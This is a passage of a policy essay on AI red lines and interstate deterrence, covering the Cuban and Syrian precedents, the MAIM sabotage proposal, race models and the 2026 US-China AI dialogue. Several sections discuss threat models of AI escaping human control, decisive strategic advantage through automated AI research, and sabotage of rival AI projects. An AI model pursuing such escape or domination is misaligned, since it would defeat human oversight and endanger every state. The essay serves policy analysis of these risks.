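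On this account, Press is right that targets look at a rival's interests, but they infer those interests partly from its past behavior. Suppose a target thinks a rival is equally likely to regard crossings of AI thresholds as grave or as minor. A rival that regards them as minor ignores every crossing, while one that regards them as grave ignores 20 percent. After one ignored crossing, the target's estimate of the chance that the rival regards them as grave falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

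An unrelated failure should matter much less. If the rival had ignored a distant border dispute, which it would do 80 percent of the time even if it regarded AI crossings as grave, the estimate would drop only to about 44 percent. The historical record has a similar pattern. Countries that backed down over territory were more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while backing down over other matters had a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect on such challenges.

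Experiments also show that people pay attention to past behaviour. In one laboratory game, a defender faced a series of players who each chose whether to challenge. Players who had seen the defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge. Defenders tried to build a reputation for toughness even when they faced only four players, and in the early rounds they did so as often as defenders who faced eight.

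*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2021) used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical case at once to see which ones sway people's judgement. It concluded that ordinary citizens are "intuitive deterrence theorists" who consider a country's capabilities and stakes, as Press would expect, but also its past behaviour and whether it has made a sacrifice to show that it is serious. Neither experiment tested heads of government, who have more information and more to lose.

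*Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports that scholars increasingly agree that both states and leaders have reputations. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, countries that uphold their alliances get better terms from later partners, and governments that make concessions to separatists face more challenges.

For AI, this evidence supports a limited version of the worry that every ignored line weakens the next. A government that announced an AI red line and then let a rival cross it would probably make its later AI lines a good deal less credible, but would do much less damage to the credibility of its promises to defend allies. The evidence also implies that the first AI red lines will have little relevant history behind them, so a rival would have to judge them mainly by the government's visible interests, power and preparations.

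### What the Cuban Missile Crisis adds

A responder that would rather not retaliate when its red line is crossed can still benefit if it acts quickly. Declassified documents from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which involved eleven red lines, suggest that a violation opens a short window of credibility in which the violator fears retaliation. During that window, the state that drew the line can offer not to retaliate in exchange for a concession. As the fear fades, the state has less to bargain with.

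In September 1962, President John F. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba, but the Soviet leadership went ahead. Kennedy did not attack when he learned of the missiles. On 22 October he announced the discovery and a naval blockade, and Soviet leaders had good reason to fear that an attack would follow. Six days later, they agreed to remove the missiles. History News Network's *The Other Terrifying Lesson of the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes a second American demand, long kept secret, that Soviet forces immediately stop firing on reconnaissance planes. Soviet forces had shot one down on 27 October, and the United States had not struck back. In both cases, the United States could bargain with the threat of an attack because it had not yet carried one out.

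The pressure was less effective at removing the roughly 41,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. Most eventually left, but more because Soviet relations with Fidel Castro worsened than because of American threats. The Soviet Union didn't remove its missiles out of fear alone, since Kennedy also agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. This was a single crisis between two leaders afraid of nuclear war, so the window may be shorter or weaker when less is at stake.

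The short period in which a threat is credible would be hard to use against a rival's AI project. The rival is probably most afraid when it learns that others have detected that it crossed the threshold. A government that then spent months arguing about the evidence would act too late. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm the Critical rating for its Astra model, even with complete access to it. A foreign intelligence service would probably need much longer, so it would help to agree in advance on how much evidence is enough and which concession to ask for.

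### Clear demands and vague consequences

Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis often combined a clear demand with a vague threat. A vague threat does less harm than a vague demand, because it lets the responder choose an action that is worth taking at the time. In the earlier example, a government that threatened air strikes would be bluffing, while one that threatened only export controls would reassure the target that nothing worse was coming. If the government says only that crossing the line will have serious consequences, the target can expect export controls and cannot quite rule out air strikes.

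Data on economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000 offer some support for this. Governments were specific about their demands in 74 percent of sanctions threats, and these threats succeeded more often than the rest. They were specific about the consequences in only 47 percent.

*Deterrence Warning Messages* (Michaels, 2025), a guide written for NATO, gives an example of vague threats that failed. As Russia gathered forces around Ukraine in late 2021, Western governments warned of "consequences", then of "massive" or "severe" ones. Some specified economic sanctions. The threats barely grew stronger over several months as the danger increased, and governments avoided even ambiguous statements that might have left open direct military intervention. Russia could therefore be fairly sure that they would not intervene directly. Vague wording strengthens a threat only if the target can imagine a worse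 response than the one the responder has already specified.

Michaels distinguishes a threat, which refers to consequences, from a caution, which only tells the other side that an action is unwelcome. In a slow crisis, states tend to begin with cautions, so that the other side can back down before it has committed itself. Starting with cautions suits a capability that develops over months. But a government that issues the same mild caution after each new AI model may teach its rival to expect no consequences.

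Michaels acknowledges that all such advice rests on weak evidence. Everyone can see when deterrence fails, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a state held back because of a warning. The lessons therefore come mainly from failures, and nobody knows how often similar warnings worked.

### The Syrian line

In August 2012, President Barack Obama said that the movement or use of a large quantity of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would be a red line and would change his thinking about intervention. A year later, the Syrian government killed many people in a chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Obama prepared air strikes in response but did not carry them out. In September 2013, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under a deal between the United States and Russia.

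The American threat against Syria met the condition poorly. Limited air strikes had an uncertain chance of preventing further attacks, and they might have drawn the United States into another war. *The Thick Red Line* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2017) notes that Obama had won office partly by stressing his opponents' support for the invasion of Iraq, so Syria had reason to think he would be very reluctant to enter a new war. The United States, France and Britain had all made statements meant to deter chemical attacks, but their response to Ghouta was disorganised. Lewis and Tertrais leave open whether the American policy was wise, but conclude that the government carried it out badly and needlessly harmed its relations with France.

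Critics saw Obama's handling of Syria as a disaster for American credibility, and in 2014 Senator John McCain blamed Obama's foreign policy for the crisis in Ukraine. Research on reputation only modestly supports this claim, because Syria and Ukraine involved different adversaries and stakes. By Press's account, Russia would have judged American threats over Ukraine mainly by American power and interests there.

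The deal seems to have made use of a short period when the threat was credible. Syria gave up chemical weapons while it still feared an attack, and in return Obama dropped strikes he was reluctant to carry out. This was probably a better outcome than a few days of bombing would have produced. But Syrian forces used chemical weapons again later, after the fear of 2013 had faded. A concession won this way needs a means of enforcement that still works once the threat is no longer believed.

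### Whether both sides see the danger

For most dangers on the lists of AI thresholds, no government can point to a past catastrophe like the Ghouta chemical attack, so a target must guess how seriously the responder takes the danger. Guessing is easier if the target shares the fear, because it can then consult its own view. If it thinks the danger is imaginary, it may take a threat as a bluff or as an excuse to hold back a competitor.

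Belief in the danger can also change what each state wants. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind an AI race as a game between two states. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose both governments come to believe that any race, even by one state alone, carries a risk of catastrophe that lowers each state's score by 3 points. The table gives one state's score.

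| What the other state does | Hold back, no shared risk | Race, no shared risk | Hold back, with shared risk | Race, with shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Races | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

Without the shared risk, a state scores higher by racing whatever the other does. Stopping it would take a threat that it expects to lower its score by more than 1 point, even when the other holds back. With the shared risk, a state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so, so it needs assurance about the other state more than it needs threats. But if only one state believes in the risk, the other will race. The state that believes in the risk will expect this and race too, because it scores −1 by racing and −3 by holding back.

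Two governments can also fear different things. One may worry that an AI system will escape human control, whoever builds it, while the other may worry only that its rival will build the system first. Fear of a rival's lead can make a threat against that rival believable, but it gives a government no reason to stop its own project and may give it a reason to hurry.

American official language mostly expresses the second fear, that a rival will get ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and called victory imperative. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude from these documents that Washington would regard a Chinese lead as a grave loss, but would find little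 evidence in them that Washington feared the technology itself enough to stop at a line of its own.

The Chinese evidence is more indirect. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. These military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they may hold Washington responsible for whatever an American company builds, even if the government had little to do with it. But we cannot infer from writings about a Go program how Chinese leaders view a model that automates AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that the two countries were yet in a race to AGI. Anyone who designs a red line on the assumption that Washington and Beijing fear the same capability is guessing, and the line will work only if the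 guess is right.

A government that did fear the technology could make its fear more visible by restricting its own companies. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* argues that leaders can gain a reputation abroad through their choices at home, and cites a report that one of Ronald Reagan's domestic decisions impressed Soviet officials. If a state halted its own automated research, a rival would have much better evidence of its fear than a speech could give. The halt would be convincing partly because the state would lose ground if the rival continued.

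### When the programme itself provokes a response

A state can also cross a line that its rival has never announced. Patell and Guest consider what might happen if the United States seemed close to building AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Other governments might fear that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely across all forms of power. At worst, they might fear for their countries' survival and be tempted to attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

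Patell and Guest do not claim that such an advantage is possible. The United States would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which might be very hard against a nuclear power. The danger of an attack depends on what the rival believes. This is also why some strategists hope that states could deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage.

The credibility condition now applies to the rival, which must decide whether to respond. Patell and Guest identify three things the rival may doubt: whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 50, 40 and 30 percent, each assuming that the one before holds. The combined chance is 6 percent. If the rival would lose 20,000 in that event, its perceived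 loss is 1,200. An attack with the earlier 30 percent chance of success is then worth 360 to the rival, slightly less than the 400 it would lose by attacking.

If the last estimate rises from 30 to 40 percent, the attack is worth 480, enough for the rival to gain by attacking. If reassurance cuts the estimate to 15 percent, the attack is worth only 180. Reassurance can therefore work even if the rival doesn't completely trust the United States. Patell and Guest think reassurance is most useful when a rival is still unsure, and would probably fail against a government convinced both that the advantage was coming and that the United States wanted to use it.

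### How a state could show restraint

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make it easy. They say governments should compare restraint with alternatives such as preserving a balance of AI power, but they don't claim it is the best way to avoid a war. They discuss measures that the United States could begin soon and three that are much more speculative: escrow, active shields and automatic degradation.

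| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Repeated contact gives some evidence of American aims | Words are cheap, and aims may change |
| Respect for sovereignty written into the rules AI models are trained to follow | Models would refuse to help attack another state's survival | Developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably |
| More power for Congress over first strikes | A president who ignored Congress would pay a political price | An AI-enabled strike might fall outside the legal definition of armed conflict |
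| Escrow | The United States would lose assets held by a third party if it broke its word | The deposit might be too small to matter |
| Active shields | Some weapons could fire only in response to an attack | They must make up enough of the arsenal and resist deception |
| Automatic degradation | A first strike would disable key American assets | An enemy might fake the trigger |

Most of these measures have two problems. Patell and Guest call the first a power shift. A penalty that deters the United States today might not deter it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second is a type shift. A government with peaceful aims may be replaced, or may change its mind when domination becomes possible, so a rival can learn little about the future from even a sincere promise.

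Because of the power shift, the United States could not reassure its rival by spending money on a gesture. Suppose an aggressive US government would gain 1,000 from dominating the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. A gesture costing 200 would prevent an attack that would cost either government 400. Both would pay for the gesture, so the rival could not tell which one it faced. The aggressive government would be more willing to pay, since it has more to gain from being left alone.

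A deposit of 1,200 that the United States loses only if it attacks would work better, because domination would then leave it 200 worse off. But if AI raised the gain from domination to 10,000, the deposit would no longer be enough. A government could also wait until its deposit was repaid and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in another country indefinitely and letting the United States use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment.

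Public promises put a leader's reputation at risk instead of money. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that the prospect of such a penalty can make assurances credible. They doubt the penalty would be large enough here, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and other governments would have little power to punish a state that dominated them.

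The most complete reassurance would be to make domination impossible, for example by building only AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them. But the rival would need to verify this for every system it knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. It would also have to worry about later systems and about weapons that AI had helped invent. Some reassurances could cause alarm. If the Pentagon announced that it would use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression, a rival might conclude that the weapons were nearly ready.

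Diplomacy, legal limits and rules for models are probably worth trying together, because each could lower a rival's estimate a little, and that may be enough if the rival is uncertain. The stronger measures would also limit the threats a state could make. If the United States made most of its arsenal incapable of striking first, it would find it harder to threaten force against a foreign data centre that crossed an AI red line. It would have to rely on other penalties or keep an exception for such strikes, and its rival would have to believe that the exception covered nothing else.

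## Deterring a rival state's AI project

A government that doubts a rival's promises of restraint may threaten to disable the rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such threats will arise by default and could keep the peace. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

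The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to act before its rival finishes the AI project, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this approach to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme.

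### The premises

MAIM depends on four premises:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the system, it would endanger them anyway.
2. Rivals will recognise this in time and would rather sabotage the project than accept either outcome.
3. They will be able to, because the most advanced AI needs large data centres that are hard to hide or protect.
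4. A government that expects sabotage will not make the bid.

Critics doubt even the first premise. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two policy researchers, point out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, so neither country may ever gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automating AI research could turn a country's small lead into a very large one. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to dominance, because even a superintelligent system might fail to disable all of a rival's warheads, and a few dozen remaining warheads would be enough for a terrible retaliation.

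The third premise has better support, at least for now. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers might still get into the facility.

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because states need only recognise their situation, without signing anything. They still want governments to maintain it by explaining to each other how their responses would escalate, building data centres far from cities, keeping advanced chips away from terrorists, and agreeing not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. The standoff should not last for decades, and states might eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits.

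In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for the case where the United States leads. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power at 70 percent. If China expects this, he thinks it is 60 percent likely to attack the American project, and if it attacks, the United States is 60 percent likely to back down. The product is about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But he counts China as attacking only if the attacks cause a six-month delay, so his first two figures already imply at least a 42 percent chance of that delay. The 25 percent is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States also backs down.

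### The suggested red line

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully automated AI research as the activity to deter. They call it an "intelligence recursion" because AI systems would design their successors without human help. In their example, an AI researcher works 100 times as fast as a person, so ten thousand copies would do the work of about a million people. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take one year.

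Hendrycks later gave a fleet of thousands of such systems as an example of a red line. He expected the process to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. This line comes later than some that companies have considered. Karnofsky's tripwire for automated research, for example, also covers models that greatly accelerate progress while people still do part of the work.

### Denial, punishment and seven conditions

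*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most systematic test of the proposal. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants a halt to superintelligence development, so it shares the fear behind MAIM but doubts the method.

The essay distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades the target that its action will fail, as when a government arms an ally to resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens to leave the target worse off even if its action succeeds, as economic sanctions might do to an invader. Denial tends to be more stable when the responder really can make the action fail.

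MAIM begins as deterrence by denial, because sabotage would interfere with the project itself. Its escalation ladder starts with spying, then moves to covert interference, open interference and physical attacks on data centres. The final step, wider hostilities that include threats to assets unrelated to AI, is deterrence by punishment.

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) weak on most of them, even after taking into account Hendrycks and Khoja's later defence of it.

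| Condition | Does MAIM meet it? |
|---|---|
| The target cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the line | Partly |
| The responder can monitor the line | Not reliably |
| The responder can state the line clearly | In outline |
| The target believes the responder is able to act | Yes for delaying a project, doubtful for stopping it |
| The target believes the responder is willing to act | Yes for covert interference, less so for open attacks |
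| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Doubtful |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Probably |

### Drawing a line at full automation

Full automation may be the most likely route to superintelligence, but a state, like a company, could stay short of the line by keeping a few people involved. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to keep them involved even if they contributed little.

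The line also leaves rivals little time to respond. A country might already have a large fleet of AI systems doing ordinary software work, which MAIM would allow. If it switched them to AI research, its rivals would have to notice and act before that research produced systems that gave it a decisive advantage.

A rule that no fleet of AI systems may develop its successors without people is easy to state, but deciding when research has become fully automated is much harder. MIRI expects rivals to approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack.

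Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line at "AGI" would mean too little to shape anyone's behaviour, and they want governments to keep clarifying what they would not tolerate.

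The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. Shutting down another country's power grid is clearly a choice to attack, but a government whose companies gradually automate their research may never make a comparable decision. The record of economic sanctions also suggests that it works better to be vague about the threatened consequence than about the demand.

If verbal warnings fail, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early sabotage to show the target that it has gone too far. They also say that MAIM can work even when the target doesn't know who attacked it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because sabotage can serve as a warning only if the target recognises it as sabotage and has some idea what prompted it. Hendrycks and colleagues value covert interference partly because it can pass for an ordinary technical failure, but then the target may blame its own engineers and carry on.

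### Watching a rival's progress

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that neither country can see the other's progress well enough for MAIM to be safe. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, gives four reasons:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it had built comparatively cheaply.
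- A breakthrough might come too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond.
- Many laboratories work on advanced AI, some of them at several sites, which stretches intelligence agencies.
- Spying can itself raise tensions, especially since an agent who monitors a project can also steal its secrets.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act. Each side would know that the other might strike on poor evidence, which would give both a reason to strike first.

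False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has secretly automated its research. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if it had, and 20 percent of the time if it had not. An alarm would then have only about a 31 percent chance of being correct, and a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong more than two times in three.

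Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They have a point, since governments would fear a hidden breakthrough even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare sabotage and be ready to use it, which makes a false alarm more likely to end in an attack.

Inspections would help a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand them, and that AI systems might one day inspect a data centre and report only whether it complies. MIRI calls the first argument circular, because the state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line, but the threat it would use to obtain them depends on already knowing that. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that would be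 closer to blackmail.

States could perhaps begin with a cruder line, such as the size of a data centre, and then negotiate closer inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja expect roughly this progression. But satellites cannot show whether people or AI systems are directing the research, so the line at full automation could not take effect until states had agreed to closer inspection.

How much time a state would have to respond is also uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) states that a state must be able to detect and respond to dangerous work faster than its rival can complete it. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. MIRI notes that others think this transition could happen too fast for anyone to respond. If it took six months, and a government needed four months to detect it and one to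 decide what to do, the government would have one month left to act.

Barnett and Scher identify another difficulty with MAIM, which requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. The most demanding company thresholds conflict with this requirement because they call for protection against theft by states. A developer that achieved such protection would make its model harder to steal, but it would also make MAIM less reliable.

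### Stopping a project or delaying it

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project. Developers monitor a model's performance during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Damage to equipment may also be limited. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the two tabletop exercises on AI conflict that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and both projects slowed but continued. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

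Repeated attacks may also become less effective, because each one reveals a weakness the victim can repair. Barnett and Scher ask whether states might eventually run out of ways to attack. A targeted government could move its work underground or spread it across many sites, although this would be slow and expensive.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that has to defend its project against sabotage has less to spend on research and may prefer a less provocative way of improving its models. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses all talks, its rivals learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on better verification.

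How much a delay achieves depends on which danger it is meant to address. It can defeat a bid for dominance, particularly if the two countries are as close as Wildeford and Delaney believe. If one country is six months ahead, sabotage that sets it back six months removes its lead. A delay does much less to prevent somebody from losing control of a superintelligent system, unless the countries use the extra time to make the technology safer or agree on limits. Otherwise, both might still build one, only later and with a smaller gap between them.

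### Whether the threat outweighs the prize

A threat of sabotage is most believable when the attacker has least to lose by carrying it out. States already spy on one another's technology and carry out cyberattacks, so a warning of covert interference needs little explanation. A missile strike on a data centre in another nuclear power's territory would be a far bigger step. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little, so American leaders might take a new one for a bluff.

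Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threatening another country's AI project is itself coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence against a state seeking total power, and expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger. They note that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may change as they expect, but a threat made before then will be less credible.

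Even a believable threat may be too weak, because the rival stands to gain so much. Suppose success would be worth 1,000 to a government and the project costs 100. If sabotage cuts the chance of success from 80 percent to 40 percent, the government still expects to gain 300 and will continue. Sabotage alone would deter it only if it cut the chance of success below 10 percent. If the chance stayed at 40 percent, the responder would have to add an expected punishment of more than 300, which means escalating towards wider hostilities.

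Rehman and colleagues go further and argue that a government loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. This overlooks two benefits of stopping early. The government saves the money it has not yet spent, and it can probably keep the AI work that its rivals accept.

MIRI's last condition is only that leaders consider costs and benefits, which most do. It is harder to predict how leaders would weigh them. Those who dislike risk might abandon a project that a rival was likely to wreck, even if the expected gain was positive, while those who expected to fall permanently behind might take the risk. A government that relies on private companies might also let them continue for fear that intervening would lose it the race.

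MIRI concludes that a workable threat needs an earlier line, drawn at chips and computing power.

### When fear of disaster does not slow a race

Fear of a shared disaster might seem enough to make each state hold back without any threat from its rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. The paper, whose first version dates from December 2025, models two players racing to deploy AGI. In its simplest form the winner takes the whole prize, and each player compares two expected results:

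deploy first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

wait = −(1 − π)D

Here V is the value of the prize, π is the chance that the system is safe, D is what each player loses in a disaster, and I is the cost of deploying. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it does not affect the choice. A player deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each player 1,000, and deploying costs 40. A player will deploy once the prize is worth more than 50, but it expects a net loss from deploying unless the prize is worth at least 300. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With a prize of 200, for example, a player expects to lose 80 if it deploys and 200 if it waits, so it deploys. If the cost of a disaster doubles to 2,000, the break-even value rises to 550 but the trigger stays at 50,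 so the suicide region grows and players deploy just as readily.

This result comes from assuming that the player who waits faces exactly the same risk of disaster as the player who deploys, because the rival will certainly deploy if given the chance and its system will be just as unsafe. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive.

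A weaker assumption is that when a player waits, its rival deploys only some of the time. Otherwise, nobody deploys and nobody loses anything. The table shows how valuable the prize must be under this assumption before a player deploys.

| Chance that the rival deploys if you wait | Trigger if a disaster costs 1,000 | Trigger if it costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 50 | 50 |
| 90 percent | 75 | 100 |
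| 50 percent | 175 | 300 |
| 0 percent | 300 | 550 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the top one. Even a 10 percent chance that the rival would also hold back makes it matter slightly. Tan's conclusion is therefore a good description only of governments that are sure the other side will deploy.

A RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues gives a more hopeful result, that mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, while his own starts when the rival is already accelerating. Which model fits the United States and China depends on whether they are already racing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that they were.

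The model also assumes at first that both players are equally careful. Tan shows that a player who thinks its own system is safer will deploy sooner as the disaster gets worse, because it believes it is protecting everyone from a careless rival. In the example, a player that puts its own chance of being safe at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent would deploy even for a worthless prize. If it instead puts the rival's chance at 85 percent, its trigger for deploying rises from 50 to about 113. Governments and companies are probably more inclined to trust themselves, so unequal trust is likely to speed up a race more often than it slows one.

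Tan's remedies change what the players stand to gain or lose. Guaranteeing the loser a quarter of the prize would raise the trigger in the example from 50 to 100. A penalty that fell only on the player who deployed would also raise the trigger, because it would not cancel out. Tan suggests making developers forfeit money if they deploy without a safety certificate, but no authority could impose this on a great power. The threat of sabotage might have the same effect. An expected penalty of 200 for deploying would raise the trigger to 300, the point at which deploying breaks even.

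A state that could stop its rival's project would also have an alternative to deploying its own system or waiting for disaster. To that extent, MAIM addresses the assumption that drives the race. But Tan warns that better monitoring could backfire near the end, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out its own unsafe system. The inspections that MAIM needs could therefore calm a race for years and then speed it up just before deployment.

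### The US-China dialogue

Each government's expectations of the other depend partly on whether they talk. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a separate channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

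The United States and China did not fully agree on what to call the subject of their talks. The White House named them the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. But a ministry spokesman kept calling the talks an artificial intelligence dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

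The US-China agreement on a communication channel for AI incidents contained no capability threshold. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not specified when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, two experts suggested how a threshold might develop. Technology analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

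These thresholds would cover incidents rather than abilities, and crossing one would prompt a message rather than an attack. They are much easier to agree on than a ban on automated research, because neither side has to give up any progress and the government where an incident begins can often confirm it without inspecting the other's laboratories. A working channel could also prevent one of the mistakes that worry Arnold, if it let a government explain that a runaway agent was an accident. It would do little about covert sabotage, which the attacker has no reason to report.

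US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could also cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both governments have an interest in preventing these dangers, whichever of them leads in AI. Agreeing to limit their own most advanced projects would be harder. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can currently achieve together, because China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

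On 11 November 2026, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported a speech in which Bessent said that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the warning channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In the quoted remarks, he did not mention any capability that either country had agreed to limit. Shared testing methods could still help with a later agreement, since the two governments cannot settle on a capability threshold until they share a way to tell whether a model has reached it.

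## Early and cheap, or late and consequential

Even governments that used the same test would still have to decide how far short of the danger to draw the line. People often recommend an early line on the grounds that little is lost by stopping at that stage, but whether that is true depends on who would bear the loss and what they would give up.

### Three senses of "cheap"

A line is easy to obey if the company or state it restrains gives up little by staying below it. A crossing is easy to detect if others can tell quickly and confidently that it has happened. The line is easy to enforce if the responder loses little by carrying out the response.

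Adopting a line, monitoring it and enforcing it can differ in difficulty. A nuclear test is usually easy to detect, for example, but punishing a state that has just shown it has a bomb is dangerous. A company could have promised in 2015 never to let AI systems run its research without people. It would have given up nothing, because no system could do the work, but outsiders would have struggled to check the promise.

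| Where the line sits | Cost of obeying | Cost of detecting | Cost of enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and large data centres | High, because useful models need them too | Low while the sites are large | Low for export controls, very high for air strikes |
| A model that passes a test for a dangerous ability | Low if safeguards are ready, otherwise high | Moderate for the developer, high for a rival state | High for a company that must halt its own work |
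| Fully automated AI research | None until AI can do the research, then very high | High, because it looks like ordinary software work | Very high, because the violator may soon be far ahead |

These burdens also change over time. Anthropic's pledge to pause, for example, was much easier to make in 2023 than to keep in 2026. A government can likewise announce a late line years ahead, when nobody has to give up anything, but it will have to enforce the line when obeying it means giving up a lot.

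### The case for an early line

Advocates of an early pause argue that AI able to replace human workers would be worth so much that companies and their lobbyists would fight any attempt to stop it, so they want to halt development before anyone can sell such a system. They also doubt that even a careful developer would judge the risk well at the last minute, with profits at stake and rivals close behind.

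Opposition to AI may grow along with its value, however. Many people already dislike the technology, and if it starts taking their jobs, they may demand a pause that seems politically impossible today. Advocates of an early pause accept this as an important counterargument. But anger about jobs could easily lead to the wrong rule, such as a limit on layoffs, which would not stop a company from automating its own research.

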